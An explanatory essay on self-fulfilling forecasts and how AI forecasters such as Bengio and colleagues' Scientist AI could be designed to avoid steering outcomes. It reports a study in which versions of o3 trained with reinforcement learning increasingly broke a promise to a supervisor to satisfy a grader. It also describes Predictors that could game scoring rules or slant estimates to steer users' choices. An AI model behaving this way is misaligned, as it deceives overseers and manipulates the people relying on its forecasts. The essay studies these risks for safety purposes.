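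Oesterheld and colleagues give an upper bound on the error, which is the steepest slope of the reaction times the largest value of G′/G″, both in absolute value. The bound is half the slope for squared error and about 0.22 times the slope for the logarithmic score. In the example with a slope of a quarter, the bound is 12.5 points, close to the actual error of 11. For the startup, whose steepest slope is about 1.33, the bound under the logarithmic score is 30 points, but the actual error is only 3.

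If there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues describe paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. They prove that every rule that guarantees a very small error has this drawback. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given steepness. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and randomly generated linear reactions, the average distance between the announced and real probabilities was 0.10.

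The program that builds the list might not catch a forecaster of this kind. If the program grades the model only on the forecast it announces, the model can answer "97 per cent" to all 101 questions, which leaves 97 per cent as the only match. The founder then has only one forecast to choose from, and the company succeeds with probability 0.942. The program checks whether the model's answers match the announcements, but it has no independent information about how investors would react.

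### Training methods that remove the incentive

A model's training determines whether it learns to maximise its score in this way. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, another post by Treutlein and Hudson, compares training methods that treat the outcome as given with methods that reward the forecaster for changing it.

Many machine learning methods repeatedly move a model's output a small step in the direction that would improve its score. If the method treats the outcome as given, the push on a forecast p is G″(p) × (g(p) − p). This push is always towards the resulting probability, g(p), and is zero only when the forecast equals it. If the method also counts the forecast's effect on the outcome, the push has a second term, g′(p) × G′(p). For the startup at 0.9, the first term is zero and the second is about 1.75 under the logarithmic score, so training would raise the forecast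 to 0.975. A stop-gradient is a programming instruction that leaves out the second term.

| Training method | Where it leads |
|---|---|
| Repeatedly replace the forecast with the probability it produced | A self-consistent forecast, if it settles |
| Adjust the forecast towards each observed outcome | A self-consistent forecast, if it settles |
| Keep regret low, compared with the best forecasts for the outcomes that occurred | Average error falls to zero, though the forecast may keep moving between fixed points |
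| Average the forecasts of many small traders in a market | Close to a self-consistent forecast |
| Make a forecast more likely whenever it earned a high score (policy gradients) | The highest-scoring forecast |
| Learn the average score of every possible forecast and announce the best | The highest-scoring forecast |
| Try many training methods and keep the one whose forecasts scored best | Favours methods that find the highest-scoring forecast |

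The last method can undo the effect of a stop-gradient. Even if each training run treats outcomes as given, the search keeps the runs whose forecasts happened to make the world more predictable. A company could do the same unintentionally by releasing several models and continuing with the one that had the best forecasting record.

These results describe what a model converges to in training. Treutlein and Hudson caution that a model may still pursue a different objective on new questions, even if training gave it the right incentives. A self-consistent answer also wouldn't be enough for the startup's founder, who needs accurate estimates for all the other announcements too.

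### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues forbid any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of what its released answers cause. This rule applies to the whole training process, including the objective, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep, so it would rule out the company's contest between released models. Outcomes observed after release can be used only as ordinary records in the dataset for a later training run.

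They also give this idea, consequence-invariance, a mathematical form. Take futures that were equally likely before training, and swap their labels without changing anything about the past. If σ stands for the swap, the training process should satisfy

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

Here ν gives the probability that training turns one Predictor, Qₜ₋₁, into the next, Qₜ. The equation requires this probability to stay the same when both Predictors are relabelled. If training favoured Predictors that brought about one of these futures, swapping the labels would make it favour the other, and the equation would fail.

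The condition can prevent a Predictor from steering the counter that moves one step left or right each turn. Any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 that the Predictor forecasts for a right move comes true, so without the condition it could announce 3/4 whenever the counter is left of position 10 and 1/4 whenever it is right of 10. The counter would then drift towards 10 at an average of half a step per turn, and checking the forecasts against events would reveal no inaccuracy, because every forecast would be correct.

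In this example, swapping left and right gives an equally likely future. Let b(z) be the announced probability of moving right from position z, minus one half. A consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy b(−z) = −b(z), so any pull to the right at position 3 requires an equal pull to the left at −3. The Predictor that steers towards 10 announces 3/4 at both positions, so it breaks the condition.

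The protection is incomplete. A Predictor could still steer the counter towards zero, because that behaviour is unchanged when mirrored. The result also depends on assuming beforehand that all released forecasts are equally likely. Bengio and colleagues add that the protection's strength depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be expressed in the Predictor's questions, but they don't analyse how many do. The startup example has no obvious symmetry of this kind, because success and failure have very different consequences and the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.8 on the reaction curve has no counterpart at 0.2.

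An individual Predictor can also violate the condition by making lopsided errors, even if its training process satisfies it. The safety argument therefore needs a separate claim that training rarely produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, after the guardrail has checked them, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit. They sort Predictors into bands with similar training losses and prove that

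probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply the fraction by a thousand, the bound would be one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health support chatbot. Causing severe harm to 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to miss the danger in 100 exchanges with each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

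The theorem follows from simple algebra if C is finite, but it is useful only if C × R is small. Nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues give a structural argument that R is small, but they haven't shown that it holds for any specific scenario. They also leave open how the informal ban on consequence-based signals relates to the formal symmetry. Their guarantee doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

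That exclusion matters for the founder's list. The optimistic forecasts disappear if the model's estimates for the eleven announcements from 80 to 90 per cent are each half a point too low. A model that is slightly pessimistic about the company will make all eleven errors without coordinating them or remembering its earlier answers. The bound may be reassuring about elaborate plots that depend on thousands of errors, but it protects much less against a small bias that happens to determine which forecasts people see.

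### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Experimental evidence suggests that rewarding a model can teach it to aim to satisfy the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. This run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

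A model that does what its developers want and one that does what its grader rewards will behave alike whenever developers and grader favor the same behavior. To distinguish them, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

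| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences on matters such as quotation marks, although the trend varied between them. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved. In a separate test, an open-weight OpenAI model trained to cheat for reward shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

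This weakens the hope that models will learn to report honest estimates because doing so is simpler than maximising a score. Højmark and colleagues point out that following the grader is a strategy that works across many tasks, so reinforcement learning may make it easier to learn than honest reporting. However, Rubi and Johannes made their simplicity argument about training on historical records, and these experiments tested neither that kind of training nor forecasts that change events.

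The results support Bengio and colleagues' decision not to reward outcomes, but they don't show that this is enough. Fixed data can't reveal whether a Predictor has learned to pursue its score. If it has, and it later expects someone to grade its released forecasts against events, it will have a reason to favour 0.975 for the startup.

### How people see the list

Even if its estimates are accurate, the model can still influence the choice through the text it writes around them. "A 90 per cent chance of success" and "a one in ten chance of collapse" give the same odds, but may not appeal equally to the founder. The model could also put one forecast first, describe it more warmly or leave out that the extra investment would come from a pension fund.

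A program can remove much of this freedom by using the same template for every entry, sorting the entries in a fixed or random order and asking the same follow-up questions about each. Explanations are harder to standardise. In the Scientist AI, a learned component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for an answer, and the system can show these with the probability. The Predictor estimates whether each statement is true, but a selection of true statements can be one-sided.

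Even telling people that an AI has predicted their choice can affect what they choose. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* reports four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants. In the first two, each participant could take two boxes or only the second. The first box always contained $1. The second contained $3 if an AI had supposedly predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The researchers said the contents were already fixed but didn't reveal the prediction. Taking both boxes therefore paid $1 more than taking only the second, whatever the AI had predicted.

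| Study | Participants | Gave up the first box, or the equivalent, after an AI prediction | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 41% | 26% with a random wheel |
| 2 | 601 | 45% without a chat with the AI, 42% with one | 15.3% with a random process |
| 3, imagined everyday situations | 303 | 26.7% | 10.6% with no prediction, 36.6% with a human expert's prediction |

Across the first two studies, a supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the first box by 3.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70), although no AI had actually predicted anything. In the fourth study, people played the game five times, and each person's prediction stayed the same. Among those for whom it was always "both boxes", 30.6 per cent still took only one box in the last round, twice the rate with a random process in the second study.

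The effect doesn't seem to come from ignorance about AI, since participants who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the first box. It also isn't specific to machines, because the human expert had a somewhat larger effect. But the studies involved small payments or imagined situations, and participants never chose from a list of forecasts. The studies are evidence that announcing a prediction of someone's choice can change that choice, but they aren't evidence about the effects of wording or order.

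### When the model can predict the pick

Suppose the program asks the Predictor which entry the founder will pick and shows her the answer. "You will pick 0.80" might come true if she sees it, and so might "You will pick 0.90". The question about her choice then has several self-fulfilling answers, and something has to select one, just as with the original question.

Keeping the prediction private prevents it from influencing her directly, but a model that can predict her pick can also work out which list would lead to the outcome it prefers. If it predicts that she will take the highest number, it can make the company likely to fail by slightly understating the estimates between 0.8 and 0.9, even though she chooses freely from the list.

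Replacing the founder with a lottery would make the pick unpredictable only if the list had more than one entry. Choosing a different person at random has the same limit, since anyone would have to pick 0.10 if it were the only entry. Both measures protect the choice among the entries but not the list itself. Bengio and colleagues answer that a disinterested Predictor has no preferred outcome and so no reason to use its knowledge of the founder, but this depends on training having made the Predictor disinterested.

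### Tests that could settle the disagreement

Researchers could test a model's predictions of how people would react to unannounced forecasts in an artificial market where the researchers know the reaction function or can try every announcement. They would ask the model for the whole curve of outcomes against announced forecasts and compare it with the real one, especially where the curve runs close to the diagonal, the line where outcome and forecast are equal. Small crowdfunding campaigns might allow a similar test with real investors, but researchers would need thousands of campaigns and a way to avoid misleading people with forecasts the researchers expected to be wrong.

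Researchers could use the same artificial market to test incentives by training copies of one model with and without a stop-gradient, starting from many forecasts. On the startup curve, copies that treat outcomes as given should settle near 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where they start. Copies that have learned to maximise their logarithmic score should move towards 0.975 or, from low starting points, towards 0.02. The researchers should then ask all the copies for the complete curve, because an honest answer to one question doesn't guarantee honest answers to the others.

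For the safety bound, Bengio and colleagues suggest training from many random starting points and searching for dangerous Predictors with similar losses. The search could refute the claim that such Predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it couldn't confirm the claim by finding none, because it might miss some. A search for the startup problem would also have to look for small shared biases, which might not count as dangerous under the bound's definition.

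An experiment on presentation would be much cheaper. Researchers could give people the same forecasts while randomly varying the order, wording and explanations, and see how often their choices change. They could also compare explanations written by a model with explanations from a fixed template, and test whether telling people which entry the model expects them to pick makes them more likely to pick it.

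Researchers could test whether a model shapes the list around the person choosing by telling it that the pension fund will pick instead of the founder. If the investors won't know who picked, the estimate for each announcement should stay the same. A lower estimate at 0.85 when the founder is choosing would be a warning sign. But a model that recognised the test could keep its estimates steady, so it would be better to change its belief about who is choosing by training it on documents, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders.

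## What each design costs in usefulness

Even if a model's estimates are accurate and it has no incentive to slant them, the founder still needs an answer that helps her. People who agree that a design keeps the choice away from the model may disagree about whether the answer is useful. The table shows what she would learn from each design and what would then happen to her company.

| Design | What the founder learns | Company's chance of success | What she can do with the answer |
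|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | Nothing | 0.40 | Rely on her own judgement |
| List of self-consistent forecasts | 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.90 if she picks it and investors see only that number | Choose among three futures |
| Forecast for each plan | 0.60 under plan A, 0.05 under plan B | 0.60 | Adopt the better plan |
| Even draw | One of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.60 on average | Prepare for whichever future the draw selects |
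| Sealed forecast | 0.40 | 0.40 if she keeps it private, 0.31 if investors read it | Judge how she would do without a published forecast |

Not all of these figures are comparable. The plan forecasts assume that investors never see them, and the draw assumes that investors react to a drawn number as they would to any other.

### Finding one forecast and finding them all

A single probability is easy to handle. The program needs only 101 estimates to build the founder's list. Forecasts of several connected quantities are much harder to handle. If ten companies compete for the same investors, each company's announced chance can affect the other nine. There are about 10²⁰ possible announcements in whole percentages, and a program that tried a million a second would need about 3.5 million years to try them all.

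The program can search more efficiently if the reaction damps changes in the announced numbers. Let ρ be the largest factor by which the reaction can magnify such a change. If ρ is 0.9, each round of re-forecasting removes at least a tenth of the remaining error, so 44 rounds remove at least 99 per cent of it. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even one approximately stable forecast quickly becomes PPAD-complete as ρ rises above 1.

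PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though nobody may know a fast way to find it. The guarantee comes from an argument about paths. If you know one end of a path in an enormous maze, and the path never branches, it must have another end, but walking there could take longer than the age of the universe. A PPAD-complete problem is among the hardest in the class. The best-known example is computing a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone (Goldberg, 2011, *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*).

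The change from easy to hard is abrupt. With a tolerance of 0.001 on Anagnostides and colleagues' measure of error, the problem is PPAD-hard at a ρ of about 1.07, even if the reaction is linear. Coarser rounding doesn't make the search easy either. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) shows that a grid version of the fixed-point problem remains PPAD-complete when each of many quantities can take only eight values. Requiring an exact answer seems to make the search harder still, since *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) reports that exact equilibria of games with three or more players appear strictly harder to compute than anything in PPAD.

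Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems have no fast solution. But Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without assuming this, that any method that learns about the reaction only by trying announcements needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of quantities. The Scaffold in the Scientist AI uses such a method when it queries the Predictor about what would follow each release.

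The list can contain several self-consistent forecasts only if ρ is at least 1, and in that case the search for them is no longer guaranteed to be easy. The startup example is still easy to search because it involves only one number.

These results describe the worst cases, and real reactions may be kinder. Suppose the ten companies supply one another, so that raising any announced chance never lowers any real one. The program can announce 0 per cent for all ten and keep re-forecasting. In whole percentages the numbers can only rise or stay put, so within 1,000 rounds they settle at the lowest self-consistent forecast. Starting from 100 per cent leads to the highest. If the two are the same, there are no others.

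Without such structure, a program that has found one forecast may be unable to tell whether there is another. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) shows this for equilibria of two-player games by turning a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to determine whether n statements can be marked true or false in a way that satisfies a set of conditions. In the game, both players always have a fallback strategy, and there is an equilibrium in which both use it and get a payoff of 0. Each solution of the puzzle adds one equilibrium in which both players get 1, and the game has no other equilibria.

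Anyone can find the fallback, but to learn whether there is a second equilibrium, they have to find out whether the puzzle has a solution. That is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for it would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. Conitzer and Sandholm credit Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel with first proving that it is NP-hard to tell whether a second equilibrium exists. The same construction makes it NP-hard to tell whether any equilibrium gives the players a good payoff. A founder who had found only the 0.10 forecast would face much the same question.

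Counting the equilibria is even harder. Their number is the number of puzzle solutions plus one, so thirty statements can produce more than a billion equilibria, too many for any founder to read. Even when the list is short, someone has to ask whether, given k equilibria, there are at least k + 1, a question that *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (2019) considers for games.

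A program can show people the self-fulfilling forecasts it found, but there is often no guarantee that it found them all. If it misses some, the search acts as a selection rule, because where it starts and when it stops determine which futures people see. A model that left forecasts off the list would have a similar effect.

### Accurate on average

Perdomo gives a much more encouraging result by asking for less. Let x stand for what the forecaster knows about a case, p for the forecast and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A test c gives each case a weight between −1 and 1. One test might give weight only to patients over 70 with forecasts near 30 per cent. Perdomo proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an algorithm that has seen n cases can pass every test in a collection C to within

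|E[c(x, p)(p − y)]| ≤ R(n)/n + 4√((ln|C| + ln(1/δ))/n)

The left side is the average error that the test detects. R(n) is an upper limit on the total error the algorithm builds up while learning. For good algorithms it grows only like the square root of n, so both terms on the right shrink as cases accumulate. With ten tests and a 5 per cent chance of failure, one of Perdomo's versions guarantees an error of at most 0.12 after 10,000 cases and 0.012 after a million.

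That version weighs the misses of earlier forecasts, giving more weight to similar cases and similar forecasts, and announces a number at which the weighted misses cancel out. If forecasts near 30 per cent have been too low and forecasts near 40 per cent too high, it announces a number in between. After n cases, the finished forecaster randomly picks one of the n forecasting rules it used along the way and applies it to the new case.

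The theorem is consistent with the hardness results because in Perdomo's setting each outcome depends only on the forecast for that case, so the forecaster doesn't have to solve for ten interdependent companies at once. Its errors also only have to cancel out on average. But the forecaster needs many comparable cases, and its early mistakes affect real people. A founder with one company can't use the forecaster unless somebody has already trained it on thousands of others.

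Forecasts can be right on average and still be poor. In Perdomo's example, announcing p gives an event the probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher, so no announcement is exactly right. But a forecaster who announces 0.5 half the time and a number just above it the other half is right on average, and passes any test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. The average squared error is about 0.25, the worst this example allows. Announcing 0 or 1 would cut it to about 0.01.

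Suppose the event is a patient's recovery. Out of 1,000 patients, about 500 recover under the calibrated forecaster, 990 if it announces 1 and 10 if it announces 0. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer outcomes as well as match them. But announcing 1 and announcing 0 get the same score, so somebody has to prefer recovery, and a list would let them act on that preference. Every announcement in the example misses by one percentage point, so a list with a one-point tolerance would include the forecast of 1.

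### What a decision needs

How much an answer helps depends on the decision. Suppose the founder can sign a lease that will earn her £100,000 if the company succeeds and cost her £100,000 if it fails. She should sign if the chance of success is above 0.5.

If 0.90 is picked and published, she should sign, and she gains £80,000 on average. A private sealed forecast of 0.40 correctly leads her not to sign. With no forecast, she has less to go on. But if the lease were worth signing at any chance above 5 per cent, she should sign on the sealed forecast or on any of the three self-consistent ones, so knowing which of them applied wouldn't change her decision.

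Unlike the sealed forecast, the list shows that the company's future depends heavily on what investors expect. More market research wouldn't settle which of the three futures the founder gets, but she can influence her investors' expectations, for instance by getting the largest of them to commit together.

A refusal is hardest to interpret because the program may have found no self-consistent forecast or may have blocked one as harmful. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a refusal could trigger a safe fallback. A hospital, for example, might phone every discharged patient, whatever their risk. The founder has no such standard procedure.

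These answers are more useful together. The list shows her what would happen after each announcement, while the sealed forecast of 0.40 shows what would happen if she published nothing. If the list contained only 0.10, she would need the sealed forecast to see that she should not publish.

### Publishing the list

The list is useful to the founder partly because her investors haven't read it. If they read all three numbers at once, the company still has only one chance of success, so at most one of the forecasts can be correct, though each would have been if announced by itself.

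Withholding a forecast can also give investors information to act on. If investors learn that a guardrail blocked a forecast to stop a pension fund from investing too much, they can guess that the forecast was optimistic.

The founder could publish the list and then announce her choice of 0.90. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, doubt that this can work as a prediction. They argue that a fully informed group can't deliberately bring about a self-fulfilling prediction, because if everyone knows that somebody chose the number to make it come true, it is a step in a plan rather than a prediction.

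That seems right about the word "prediction", but a plan can still work. If depositors all understand that the bank is safe as long as nobody panics, announcing "nobody will panic" may keep them calm even though they know why it was announced. A plan works less well on investors who treat 0.90 as evidence about the company, for the same reason that an open lottery works less well on them. Fybish and Susnjak describe a related dispute over whether forecasters should use their influence or counteract it. Khosrowi, whose work they discuss, criticizes both positions, because using the influence can damage a forecast's credibility and counteracting it can lose real benefits.

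Where the reaction depends on evidence, the list may therefore work only if a few people see it and choose for everyone else. Those people could profit by trading before the forecast is announced. A share that pays £1 if the startup succeeds and nothing if it fails is worth about 40p before any announcement and 90p after an announcement of 0.90, so anyone who learns of that choice a day early can more than double their money. The design is meant to stop a model from steering the market, but it would also need rules to stop the people who operate it from doing so for profit.

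Little practical experience shows how readers would respond. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the Scientist AI but don't describe a running system. Hudson tested competing predictors in a simulation. None of them reports a forecasting service that offers its users several self-consistent forecasts of the same event. Economic forecasters do publish alternative scenarios, but these usually rest on different assumptions about factors such as oil prices, so they are closer to conditional forecasts.

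### Who should choose

If a forecast affects mainly one person, that person has the best claim to choose. King and Mertens discuss a patient in a coma whose doctors predict death or a severe disorder of consciousness. The doctors withdraw life support because of the prognosis and the patient's interests, and the patient dies. The prediction has come true, but nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. Two conditional forecasts, one for continuing treatment and one for stopping, would at least separate the medical estimate from the decision. The patient's earlier wishes, or a representative who knows them, could guide the decision.

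Nobody is entitled to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts of an election. Suppose undecided voters follow whoever is ahead, so that a forecast of victory for either candidate would come true. An official who picked the forecast would be picking the winner. Choosing the forecast by lottery would decide the election by chance, and letting voters choose it would amount to holding the election early. An official forecaster should probably publish nothing until the polls close, although newspapers could still publish their own forecasts.

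A public body such as the European Central Bank may have a mandate to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts in a market, but a private forecasting company does not, even if its announcements move prices just as much.

The startup's stakeholders might try to agree on a forecast. With the invented figures used earlier, either optimistic forecast at least doubles the pension fund's risk of a severe loss, so the fund would veto both, and the founder would veto the forecast of 0.10. If everyone has to agree, they get no forecast and a chance of 0.40, unless the founder can pay the fund to accept the extra risk.

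Under majority rule, the employees might have the deciding vote. If they want the company to survive but fear the frantic hiring that 0.90 would bring, 0.80 wins two to one against either alternative. Voting works less well when the forecasts can't be ordered along a single scale. For example, a new industry might move to whichever of three towns, A, B or C, a forecast names. Town A prefers A to B to C, town B prefers B to C to A, and town C prefers C to A to B. Two of the three towns then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

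In a school experiment in the 1960s, a few people chose a self-fulfilling forecast for others. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave the children of Oak School an intelligence test and told teachers that it identified pupils about to "bloom". They had actually chosen those pupils, about 20 per cent of the children, at random. When they repeated the test eight months later, those children had gained significantly more than the rest. Later researchers have warned against overstating the size of such effects.

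The random draw gave every child the same chance of selection, and the researchers made only favourable predictions. But King and Mertens point out that the researchers misled the teachers and apparently told neither the children nor their parents. The parents of the other 80 per cent of the children might well have objected to classmates getting extra encouragement. Asking for their consent would have meant revealing that the forecasts were invented, which would probably have ended the effect.

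### Who answers for the result

King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling predictions make it hard to hold anyone responsible. The forecaster can say she was only predicting, and the person who acted on the forecast can say he was only responding to it. Both treat something they influence as though it were beyond their control, which King and Mertens call a process mistake. They think the problem gets worse when companies separate the people who build predictive models from the managers who use them.

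The Scientist AI has a similar division between Predictor and Scaffold. Even if the selection rules are written down, the Predictor's developers could say they only supplied estimates, and the Scaffold's operators could say they only applied an approved rule. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse by people. Somebody therefore has to accept responsibility for the rule as well as for the accuracy of the estimates.

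The accuracy of self-fulfilling forecasts can't show whether people chose well among them. King and Mertens imagine two police captains who receive predictions of where crime will be high, after a software fault has made the predictions almost random. The first captain sends extra patrols to the predicted areas. The patrols record more crime there, so the predictions appear to work. The second captain changes which officers patrol those areas but not how many, and soon notices that the predictions are useless. The first captain has the better forecasting record because her decisions hid the fault.

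The founder's forecast of 0.90 would look accurate if 100 similar companies announced it and about 90 succeeded, but 0.10 would look just as accurate if they announced that instead and about 90 failed. King and Mertens note that controlled studies can reveal a prediction's effect on the outcome by withholding predictions from a comparison group. Where that is impractical, someone needs to keep the list of forecasts the computer offered, so that the people affected can know what the alternatives were. Then, if the person who picked 0.10 later says that the computer predicted failure, those affected can answer that it also offered 0.80 and 0.90.
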